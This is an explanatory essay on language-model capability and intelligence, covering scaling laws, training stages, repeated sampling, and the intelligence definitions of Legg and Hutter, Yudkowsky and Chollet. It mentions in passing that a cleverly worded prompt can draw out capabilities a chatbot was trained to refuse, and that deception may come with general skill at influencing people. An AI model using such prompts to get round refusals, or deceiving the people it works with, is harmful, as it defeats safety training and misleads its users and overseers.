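# Capability and intelligence in AI systems, and whether scaling produces both

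## Language models, scaling and the question at issue

Some AI researchers distinguish what a system can do from how intelligent it is. They say a system has a capability if it can reliably do a specified kind of task, by whatever means. They call it intelligent, in a more demanding sense, only if it can also plan strategically over long periods, recognise and form concepts, and formulate problems. For example, a program shows a capability when it finds a proof of a theorem it is given. Formulating the problem is a different ability, because someone had to see that the theorem was worth asking about before there was anything to search for.

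Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the distinction between capability and intelligence matter in practice. Their capabilities have grown very fast as developers have made them larger and given them more computation. Researchers disagree about whether this scaling also produces intelligence in the demanding sense.

Several writers separate capability from intelligence, but they use different terms. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish "emergent capability" from "emergent intelligence", and give the pocket calculator as an example of something with plenty of capability and no intelligence. The mathematician Terence Tao prefers the term "artificial general cleverness", by which he means solving broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. A 2025 forum post uses a third phrase in its title,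 *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*. The distinctions also differ slightly in substance. Krakauer and colleagues judge intelligence by whether a system does more with fewer ideas, whereas Tao cares about how it reached its answer.

Researchers disagree partly because they start from different ideas of what intelligence is. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) distinguish "realists", who take intelligence to be a single capacity that can be measured in any system, from "pluralists", who take it to be many capacities, each tied to its own setting. Realists tend to interpret a smooth curve of improvement as progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists interpret the same curve as better scores on particular tests, so more data of the same sort will not resolve the disagreement.

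### Learning to predict text

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next.

In the first stage of training, which developers call pre-training, the model starts with random parameters. It predicts the next token in a text, the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the right token would have had a slightly higher probability. The program repeats this an enormous number of times on more text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*,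 point out that a good deal about the next word can be predicted from the phrase "the cat jumped on the".

Developers score a language model's predictions with a number called the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example of a model that is given "I really like" and has to predict the next token, "chocolate". The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. Averaging the loss over all the tokens in a body of text gives the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. Developers compute it on text they kept out of training, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising. Raising *e* to the power of the cross-entropy loss gives the perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing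 between two equally likely tokens.

Training a model to predict words can give it other abilities, though this is not obvious. The training text includes worked sums, computer programs and legal arguments, and a model that can do a sum will predict its last line better than one that cannot. Developers train the model on prediction and then find out what it can do, rather than adding each ability separately. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes these abilities as "discovered, not designed".

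In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further and describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are essentially the same task, because text takes less space to store when a code gives short labels to whatever a predictor expects. Krakauer and colleagues would dispute whether "intelligence" is the right word for what the compressor has.

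### From predictor to agent

After pre-training, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may well write more questions. Developers therefore train it further, and the most important method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Whereas pre-training treats one token as correct at every step, reinforcement learning usually scores the outcome, so the model can find a method that no human text contained.

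Scoring is easiest where there is a verifier, a procedure that tells correct answers from incorrect ones, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. This is a large part of why models have improved so quickly at mathematics and programming. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that developers have more trouble using the method when success is hard to define or takes a long time to verify, as with the choice of a new research direction. That choice is close to problem formulation, which is part of the demanding sense of intelligence, so the best available training method is weakest on tasks close to one of the abilities in dispute.

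Developers can also use more computation after training, while the model is working on a task. This is called test-time compute. Most commonly, the model writes out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answers. Another method is to run many separate attempts and have a verifier pick one that works. Neither method changes the model's parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that producing one token takes roughly 2*N* arithmetic operations for a model with *N* parameters. Ten times as much written reasoning therefore takes about ten times as much computation.

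Jared Kaplan, that 2020 paper's first author and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that give an idea of how much these later stages add. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had almost the same pre-training loss, about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's composite index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored 137, below o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. That is probably right, but o3 also writes long chains of thought before it answers and GPT-4o does not, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of test-time compute.

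The last piece is the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. On its own, a model only produces text. The harness reads that text, carries out any commands in it, such as running tests or opening a file, and adds the results to the model's input. The model then produces its next step, and the loop continues until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The harness can also save notes that would not fit in the model's input and bring them back later. A model running in such a loop is an agent. As Raschka summarises it, pre-training gives the model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it. An agent's test score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and a better harness can raise the score without any change to the model.

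### The scaling law

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell along a strikingly regular curve as they increased the computation used in training:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α, with α ≈ 0.050

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the software splits text into tokens. The formula assumes that the developer has enough data and picks the best model size for each compute budget. It is a power law, which means that multiplying the compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. A hundredfold increase lowers it by about 21%. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million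 times as much.

The returns are therefore steeply diminishing but predictable, and that predictability matters a lot to a company deciding whether to pay for a bigger training run. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the number of parameters (exponent 0.076) and the amount of data (0.095). The shape of the network, such as its depth or width, made little difference within broad limits, so scale came to get much of the credit.

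The exponent of 0.05 is a historical figure, measured on small models by present standards and on one kind of text. The curve cannot go on for ever either, since natural language is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. Kaplan and colleagues expected their own formulas to fail at or before about a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. A 2026 textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the law with a floor:

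L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

In this formula, only the part of the loss above the floor L∞ shrinks by a fixed factor. The book treats the formula not as a theorem but as a local empirical model whose slope may differ under different conditions.

Newer figures plot loss against date rather than training compute. Pachocki reports that on a fixed test set GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. Perplexity thus fell from about 2.7 equally likely tokens to 2.2. The test set comes from OpenAI's own code, so these losses are not comparable with those of 2020. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. Raschka remarks that he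 would love to see the same plot against training compute. Without it, one cannot tell how much of the acceleration came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods or data.

Nor is loss a measure of any particular ability. It is an average over every token in the test text, most of which have nothing to do with any one skill. Krakauer and colleagues recount a well-known case, three-digit addition: a model with six billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. A smooth curve of loss would not have told anyone to expect that. Kaplan and colleagues had foreseen the difficulty, writing that smooth improvement in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". (Later work found that some of these jumps flatten into gradual improvement if one gives partial credit for nearly correct answers.)

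Rushing and Gomez-Lavin divide the "scaling hypothesis" into a weak and a strong version. The weak version is only that loss falls as a power of compute, which is testable. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities appear unpredictably as loss falls. They consider the strong version more important but, as usually stated, impossible to falsify, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

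### What "scaling" can mean

In 2020, "scaling" meant increasing parameters, data and pre-training compute. The term now also covers more reinforcement learning, more test-time compute and running many agents on one job. Only parameters, data and pre-training compute affect the loss in the scaling law.

| What grows | When the cost falls | Effect on pre-training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | In training and at every later use | Lowers it |
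| Data | In pre-training | Lowers it |
| Pre-training compute | In pre-training | Lowers it |
| Reinforcement-learning compute | After pre-training | None; the loss describes the model before this stage |
| Test-time compute | At every use | None |
| Number of agents | At every use | None |

So two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether "scaling" is slowing down. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a forum analysis from November 2026, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models with freely downloadable parameters, scores on a general capability index rose about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did for the best such models overall, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. He was unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' unpublished models. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, found in *AI capabilities progress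 has sped up* that the top score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't establish one.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the strongest models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and that public models' skills relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents inside the company completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October. But when METR, the nonprofit evaluator where Kinniment and colleagues work, asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

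## What a capability is, and how optimisation, search and learned patterns produce it

METR's staff found none of the models' test designs useful. The models may have been unable to design a useful test, or the request may have failed to bring out an ability they had. We cannot tell which from a score alone, so we first need to know what it means for a model to be able to do something.

### Succeeding when it tries

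Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the old philosophical idea that you can do something if you would do it were you to try. In their sense, a model tries to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. This requires no will or intention. The model has the capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. These conditions include the prompt's wording, how software splits text into tokens, and the rule for picking a token from the model's probabilities.

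To find out whether a model is trying to do a task, they suggest changing the input and watching the output. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks it for 23 + 34. If it is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the + sign. If the user had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be correct, but it would not change with the numbers. The better explanation would then be that the model is repeating a number, not adding. An evaluator should exclude answers the model gives when it isn't trying to add, whether right or wrong, and count the successes among the rest.

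Harding and Sharadin's definition accounts for a model that fails only because it was prompted badly. A model fresh from pre-training may respond to "What is 23 + 34?" with another sum. It might score zero on a hundred such questions, but none of its outputs was an attempt at addition, so the score is not evidence that it cannot add. If the evaluator then puts a few solved sums before each question and the model gets 97 out of 100 right, with answers that change with the numbers, then on this definition it could add all along. The solved examples made it try, whereas asking for a chain of thought raises the chance of success once it is trying. This distinction can blur, since a long enough prompt might teach a model the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case with a false-belief test, which checks whether a model understands that other people can believe untrue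 things. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still show that understanding in the probabilities it gives to the possible endings.

The definition also helps explain the effects of safety training. A chatbot trained to refuse to write hate speech has usually kept the capability but become less likely to try, so a cleverly worded prompt can still bring it out. The definition is harder to apply to a model that would never try under any prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that it can't do the task. Harding and Sharadin can handle this case by also requiring that the model have a real chance of performing some action that would typically lead to success.

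A model can also succeed without the capability by memorising answers. GPT-4 had largely memorised one well-known set of questions about cause and effect, so a high score on that set would be weak evidence that it can reason about causes. Harding and Sharadin would, however, count a shortcut as the capability if it gave the right answer in every possible case. Their behavioural test cannot separate two abilities that always produce the same behaviour, such as understanding a language and tracking which words occur together. They think telling such abilities apart may require looking inside the model.

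### Performance, competence and fair comparison

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a particular occasion, from competence, the internal knowledge that explains it. Capability lies between the two, since it requires more than one good performance, but an evaluator can establish it without knowing how the system works inside. Harding and Sharadin treat capability and competence as nearly the same thing. Separating them makes the dispute about intelligence easier to follow, because two systems can have the same capability and quite different competences.

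The psychologist Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines should take the same precautions that psychologists take with infants and animals. Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they know something about gravity and probably drop their toys because of poor motor control. Chimpanzees might have failed to speak because of their vocal tract, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which made it safer to conclude that he lacked the competence.

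To compare machines with people fairly, Firestone recommends giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each. Image classifiers had confidently labelled a meaningless pattern of stripes "crossword puzzle". They had to choose from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain the odd answer. When Firestone and Zhou gave people the same restriction, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Other researchers had found that people's ability to recognise an object from a small patch of a picture drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size, whereas a machine's accuracy declines gradually. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing the machine, its accuracy also dropped sharply.

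Some differences between people and AI systems remain even when the test is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, which is trivial for people. All nine performed at or near chance, and neither visual acuity nor the choice of labels could explain the failure. Those networks are old and were not language models, so the result is more useful as an example of fair testing than as evidence about current AI.

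The distinction should be used to avoid judging machines unfairly when they fail, as well as to avoid giving them undeserved credit when they succeed. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers apply it to language models almost only to discount successes. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that critics often score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Human scores also depend on circumstances. *H-ARC* (2024), which tested people on a set of visual puzzles, warns that its averages show how online workers perform at a given rate of pay, and that different pay or more time pressure might have changed the results.

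### Optimisation

Optimisation means adjusting something step by step to improve a given score. Language models learn by gradient descent, which lowers a score called the loss. For example, suppose a model has a single parameter, *w*, and multiplies its input by *w*. The only training example has input 2 and correct output 6, and the loss is the squared error. With *w* = 1, the model outputs 2, so the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16.

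The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. Because the slope is negative, the loss falls as *w* rises. The algorithm moves *w* in the opposite direction to the slope, by a fraction of the slope's size. If that fraction is a tenth, *w* rises to 2.6 and the loss falls to 0.64. The next two steps bring *w* to 2.92 and then 2.98. The algorithm was not programmed to multiply by three, but it approaches that rule using only the loss and its slope. Training a language model repeats the same calculation for billions of parameters at once.

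Gradient descent finds whatever improves the score, which may not be what the developer had in mind. Firestone describes how image classifiers, given a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, tended to label it "elephant" because texture had been enough to classify their training images. When Geirhos and colleagues built a training set in which only shape identified the object, the networks learned to label the picture "cat". The networks could have learned shape from the start, but they didn't need it to score well on the earlier images.

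### Search

Where there is no slope to follow, a system can generate candidates and test them. A chess program has to look ahead because a move that wins a piece now may lose the game later. With 35 legal moves per turn, a fairly typical number, there are about 1.8 billion (35⁶) lines of play six moves deep, counting both sides' moves. Looking two moves deeper multiplies that by 1,225. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) assumed about 30 legal moves per turn and a 40-move game, and estimated that there were 10^120 lines. A machine that examined a million lines a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

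Shannon therefore proposed stopping after a few moves and estimating how good each resulting position is. His evaluation function gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small corrections for things like weak pawns. The program then works backwards from these estimates, assuming that each side picks the move best for it. In his example, White has three moves, which are worth +1, −7 and −6 after Black's best reply, so White plays the one worth +1.

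A program can skip much of this tree. Suppose it has established that one move secures +1, and then finds a reply to another move that leads to −7. It can drop the second move without looking at the remaining replies, because that reply already makes the move worse than +1. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, never lowers the value of the move the program chooses. If the program looks at the best moves first, it needs to evaluate only about 86,000 of the 1.8 billion positions.

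Pruning doesn't improve a bad evaluation function, though. Shannon set his weights by hand and described some as rough estimates. Later programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero played against themselves and used gradient descent to learn how to evaluate a position and which moves to look at first. This optimisation during training reduces the computation that search needs during play.

In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, Newell and Simon (1976) doubted that brute-force search was a promising route to good chess. They were wrong about chess, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 while examining up to 200 million positions a second. But they also argued that the amount of search does not measure intelligence, and noted that human grandmasters seldom look at more than a hundred branches. Deep Blue is consistent with that argument, because it searched far more than the grandmaster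 it beat.

### Pattern application

Grandmasters can search so little because they recognise many familiar patterns. Newell and Simon estimated that master-level play takes about 50,000 stored patterns, each linked to a suitable response. Pattern application means applying regularities learned from data to new cases that resemble it, and it can replace search altogether.

A person could solve the equation 7*x* + 3 = 4*x* + 15 by trying numbers until one works. Someone who recognises it as linear will instead subtract 4*x* from both sides, subtract 3, divide by 3 and get *x* = 4 without trial and error. They can adapt the same method to 7/*y* + 3 = 4/*y* + 15, which is not linear, by replacing 1/*y* with *x*. This gives the first equation again, so *y* = 1/4. For both people and language models, much of what looks like fresh reasoning in mathematics or programming consists of retrieving a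 method and adjusting it like this.

A learned pattern can fail when a new case resembles the training data in the wrong respect. Harding and Sharadin give the example of BERT, a language model from 2018, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found that a few simple rules of thumb could explain most of its success, such as answering yes when the sentences share enough words. That rule would wrongly accept that "the lawyer slept" follows from "the judge near the lawyer slept". BERT's performance dropped on examples built so that the rules gave wrong answers.

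### Many attempts and a verifier

Running many attempts and letting a verifier pick one that works, which researchers call repeated sampling, combines optimisation in training with pattern application in each attempt and search across the attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

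1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a *p* = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *k* = 500 attempts succeeds is about 99.3%. If *p* is only 0.01%, the chance with 500 attempts is less than 5%, and reaching 99.3% takes about 50,000 attempts.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tried this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) on real software problems, using the projects' own tests as the verifier. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Models have improved enormously since, but making more attempts still raises the chance that one succeeds.

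Average scores rise more slowly than the formula suggests, because problems differ in *p*. Suppose a test has 90 problems with *p* = 10% and ten with *p* = 0.01%. A hundred attempts at each problem solve practically all of the 90 and almost none of the ten, for an average score of about 90.1%. A thousand attempts raise it only to about 91%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in real data from mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average improved only as a power law, because the model hardly ever succeeded on a small share of the problems. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, the average can follow such a power law only if the distribution of *p* has this kind of tail near zero.

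On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model that solves a type of problem in only 1% of its tries lacks the capability, because it isn't reliable. A system that gives the model 500 attempts and checks them with a verifier does have it. Harding and Sharadin would usually treat the surrounding software, or harness, as one of the conditions of the test, but where it becomes very complex they would call the whole system a new model. So anyone claiming a capability should specify whether they mean the model alone or the model in its harness.

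They also imagine a program called UNIFORM, which picks every token at random whatever the input. It could write a correct proof by luck, but if the proof is 20 tokens long and there are 50,000 tokens to choose from, it would need around 10^94 attempts. Training makes *p* large enough for 500 attempts to be worth making. Newell and Simon place intelligence in arranging for actual solutions to turn up early among the candidates. By their standard, two systems with the same success rate can differ greatly in intelligence if one relies on a high *p* and the other on a large *k*.

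### What search needs before it can start

Repeated sampling works only if someone has stated the problem, the model can generate a solution, and a verifier can pick it out. More attempts don't help if *p* is effectively zero. Brown and colleagues gave the Pythia models, which they suspected had seen little code in training, 10,000 attempts at each of a set of competitive programming problems, and the models solved none of them.

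On mathematics problems with no automatic verifier, a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. But the correct answers were hard to pick out. The researchers tried selecting answers by majority vote and by a second model's scores, and the best improvement over that range was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly. Automatic verifiers also make mistakes. In the software benchmark, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass a solution on one run and fail it on another.

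Newell and Simon held that to state a problem is to specify a test for solutions and a generator of possible ones. This was their answer to the puzzle in Plato's *Meno* of how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, because one can have the test without having the solution. A generator first requires a "problem space" in which to represent the situation, and they considered it an open question how a system comes up with one.

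They illustrated the difficulty with a chessboard that has lost two diagonally opposite corners. The problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62. One could try every arrangement, or notice that the missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and since every domino covers one of each, the dominoes can't cover the board. This argument needs almost no search once someone has thought of counting colours, but colour is not part of the original space of arrangements.

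People who distinguish capability from intelligence would like to draw the line at problem formulation. Newell and Simon saw the objection that finding a better representation might itself be a search through possible representations, which would make problem formulation the same process one level up. This is a good objection, but a search through representations needs its own generator and its own test, and it is much less clear what should count as passing that test. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but it cannot determine whether the theorem was a good way to frame the question.

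### Speaking only of capabilities

Some researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI prefer to avoid the word "intelligence". People define it differently and associate it with consciousness, so a conversation about danger easily turns into one about whether machines really think. A system good enough at planning, persuasion and research could overpower people whether or not it thought or understood anything. The word's meaning also tends to shift as machines improve. Shannon expected that skilful machine chess would "force us either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to narrow the concept of thinking.

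An ability to deceive may come with general skill at predicting and influencing people, so developers may not be able to simply leave it out. A list of capabilities obscures this by making each one look like a separate choice.

In *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, Drexler still uses the word "intelligence", but for a resource for solving problems rather than an entity with a will. Developers can copy a model, combine it with others and assign it tasks without there being a single entity that has the intelligence. He also points out that the word covers two properties, since we call children intelligent for what they can learn and adults for what they can do. In people the two always go together, but an AI developer can stop training a model and then put it to work. Drexler's argument is a good reason not to assume that a system with a set of skills is an agent. It is a weaker reason to speak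 only of capabilities, because a list of what a system can do leaves out how well it learns.

For the same reason, a list is a poor guide to new tasks. The blog post *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that when a person does something intellectually difficult, we can assume that they can do many other things, but a machine's success doesn't justify the same inference. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, describe language models that do well on advanced reasoning tests but remain unreliable at counting. They argue that most benchmarks record a score without showing why the model succeeded or failed. A model might fail a reasoning test because of its reasoning, its memory or how it combines the two.

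Fang and colleagues propose organising the list into 14 domains and 91 narrower skills, with basic abilities such as memory supporting complex ones such as planning. This could help researchers see what they have neglected. Of 15,934 papers on language models, 22.3% directly studied the meaning of language and 21.3% directly studied reasoning, while six of the domains each appeared in fewer than 2%. But Fang and colleagues took the structure from research on human cognition and have not tested whether the same dependencies hold in language models, so a model's scores in some domains may be a poor guide to its scores in others.

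Someone who wants to speak only of capabilities could add an entry to the list, "quickly learns kinds of task that are new to it". That would restore much of the ability to predict. But nobody can list in advance which tasks the entry covers, and it is close to what several researchers mean by intelligence.

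## Definitions of intelligence that go beyond performance

Several researchers have tried to define intelligence precisely enough to cover any system, human or not. One way to test a definition is to ask whether, under it, two systems that can do all the same things could differ in intelligence. If they couldn't, intelligence in that sense is only capability, perhaps over a wider range of tasks.

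### Success in every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and took from them a common core, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, which they treat as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is anything that responds to actions with observations and a numerical reward, such as a game of chess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The sum, Υ, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

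The remaining factor, 2^(−K(μ)), is a weight. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and IQ tests treat that as the right answer, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58 next.

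Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because it can do nothing useful outside chess, and chess has a small weight. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher, since nearly every environment has some regularity of this kind. Planning ahead also raises the score. In one of their examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and get a much bigger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom.

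The formula does not account for the resources an agent uses. Legg and Hutter consider resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition, and point out that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller. By the same reasoning, they would call a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block highly intelligent if it did well in enough environments, even though it holds conversations by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table.

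Two systems that behave identically always have the same Υ, so the formula can separate broad performance from narrow performance but not intelligence from performance. It favours fast learners because an agent usually misses some reward while learning, but an agent that started with ready-made answers would miss none.

No program can compute K exactly, so Υ is a definition rather than a practical test, though one could approximate Υ by testing an agent on a random sample of environments. More seriously, K depends on the "reference machine", the idealised computer on which one measures program length. If that computer had the rules of chess built in, chess would take very few bits to describe and Deep Blue would score far better. Legg and Hutter expect the choice to matter little for very intelligent agents as long as the reference machine is simple. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure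 is biased unless one restricts the choice of reference machine.

The "no free lunch" theorems imply that all agents would get the same average score if every possible environment had equal weight. Any ranking of agents therefore comes entirely from the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight. That seems fair, because a principle for choosing between hypotheses doesn't tell us which environments matter most. Running a hospital, for example, would take a very long program to describe, but few people would call it unimportant for that reason.

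### Optimisation and what it costs

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts from outcomes rather than environments. Rank every possible outcome by how much the system prefers it, and let *p* be the share of outcomes at least as good as the one it achieved. Its optimisation power is then

log₂(1/p) bits

An outcome in the best 1 of 1,024 is worth 10 bits, and one in the best millionth is worth about 20. The number of bits also determines how many random guesses it would take on average to reach an outcome, which is 1,024 for a 10-bit outcome.

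Optimisation power alone does not separate intelligence from capability, because a blind guesser with enough tries can reach any number of bits. One reader commented that if time, resources and the number of evaluations don't count, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used, so that intelligence is "efficient optimization". By this standard he calls natural selection stupid. It produced the butterfly, which no engineer can yet build, but it needed millions of species and an enormous amount of time.

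Suppose two systems both reach a one-in-a-million outcome, one with a million random tries and the other with a hundred well-chosen ones. Both exert about 20 bits of optimisation power, but the first gets 0.00002 bits per try and the second gets 0.2, which is 10,000 times as much. So systems with the same capability can differ in intelligence, measured here as optimisation power per try. This is similar to Newell and Simon's view that intelligence lies in making good candidates turn up early.

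The ratio is much less useful for comparing different tasks. A random guesser aiming for a one-in-two outcome needs two tries on average and gets 0.5 bits per try, more than the system that took only a hundred tries to reach a one-in-a-million outcome. A pocket calculator does even better, because the product of two five-digit numbers is one number out of roughly ten billion, so a correct answer is worth about 33 bits and takes almost no electricity to find. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Measuring Optimization Power*, a later discussion of Yudkowsky's posts, objected that "you can't make a desk calculator intelligent by speeding it up a billionfold."

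Six weeks after the first post, Yudkowsky changed his definition to "efficient cross-domain optimization" in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The new definition excludes the calculator, but someone still has to decide what counts as a domain and how to combine results across domains.

It is also unclear which resources to count. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue's programmers had to do their work only once, whereas the machine had to search afresh in every game. A summary of his next post, in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, gives the further option of dividing by the optimisation that went into the system beforehand. This choice matters a lot for a language model, because producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training.

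Legg and Hutter's rat example is a good objection if the resource is brain tissue or electricity. It is weaker if the resource is experience, because people tend to think a student who needs fewer examples is brighter.

### Learning a skill from little

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills from experience. He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He also separates the intelligent system from the skill program it produces, which performs the task. Deep Blue, for example, was a skill program produced by the intelligence of its programmers.

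Leaving out some weights, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The tasks are those in a chosen "scope", such as everything an adult might have to learn. Priors are the share of the information needed for a solution that the system already has when training starts. Experience is the relevant information it receives during training, measured on the same scale and counting at each step only what is new to the system. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the final solution that the simplest good solution to the training cases does not supply. If the test only repeats the training cases, generalisation difficulty is 0 and the system gets no credit for passing.

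Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a board game, one after ten games and the other after ten million. The test uses a larger board than either has practised on, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. A full description of good play takes 1,000 bits. Both programs start with 200 bits, so their priors are 0.2. The fast learner gains 80 new bits from each of its ten games, or 800 in all, so its experience is 0.8 and its score is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

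The slow learner learns almost nothing from each game, so the next game still contains a lot that is new to it. If each game contains 40 bits of new information on average, ten million games contain 400 million bits, which is 400,000 times the length of the solution. The slow learner's score is 0.5 / 400,000.2, or about 0.00000125. The two programs play equally well, but by Chollet's definition the other program is about 400,000 times as intelligent as the slow learner.

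Chollet's definition separates intelligence from capability more clearly than the other two. But the formula leaves out computation, so a system that spends a day working through its tenth game can get the same score as one that understands it immediately. Chollet and Yudkowsky could therefore rank two systems in opposite orders if one needed little data but a lot of computation and the other needed a lot of data but little computation.

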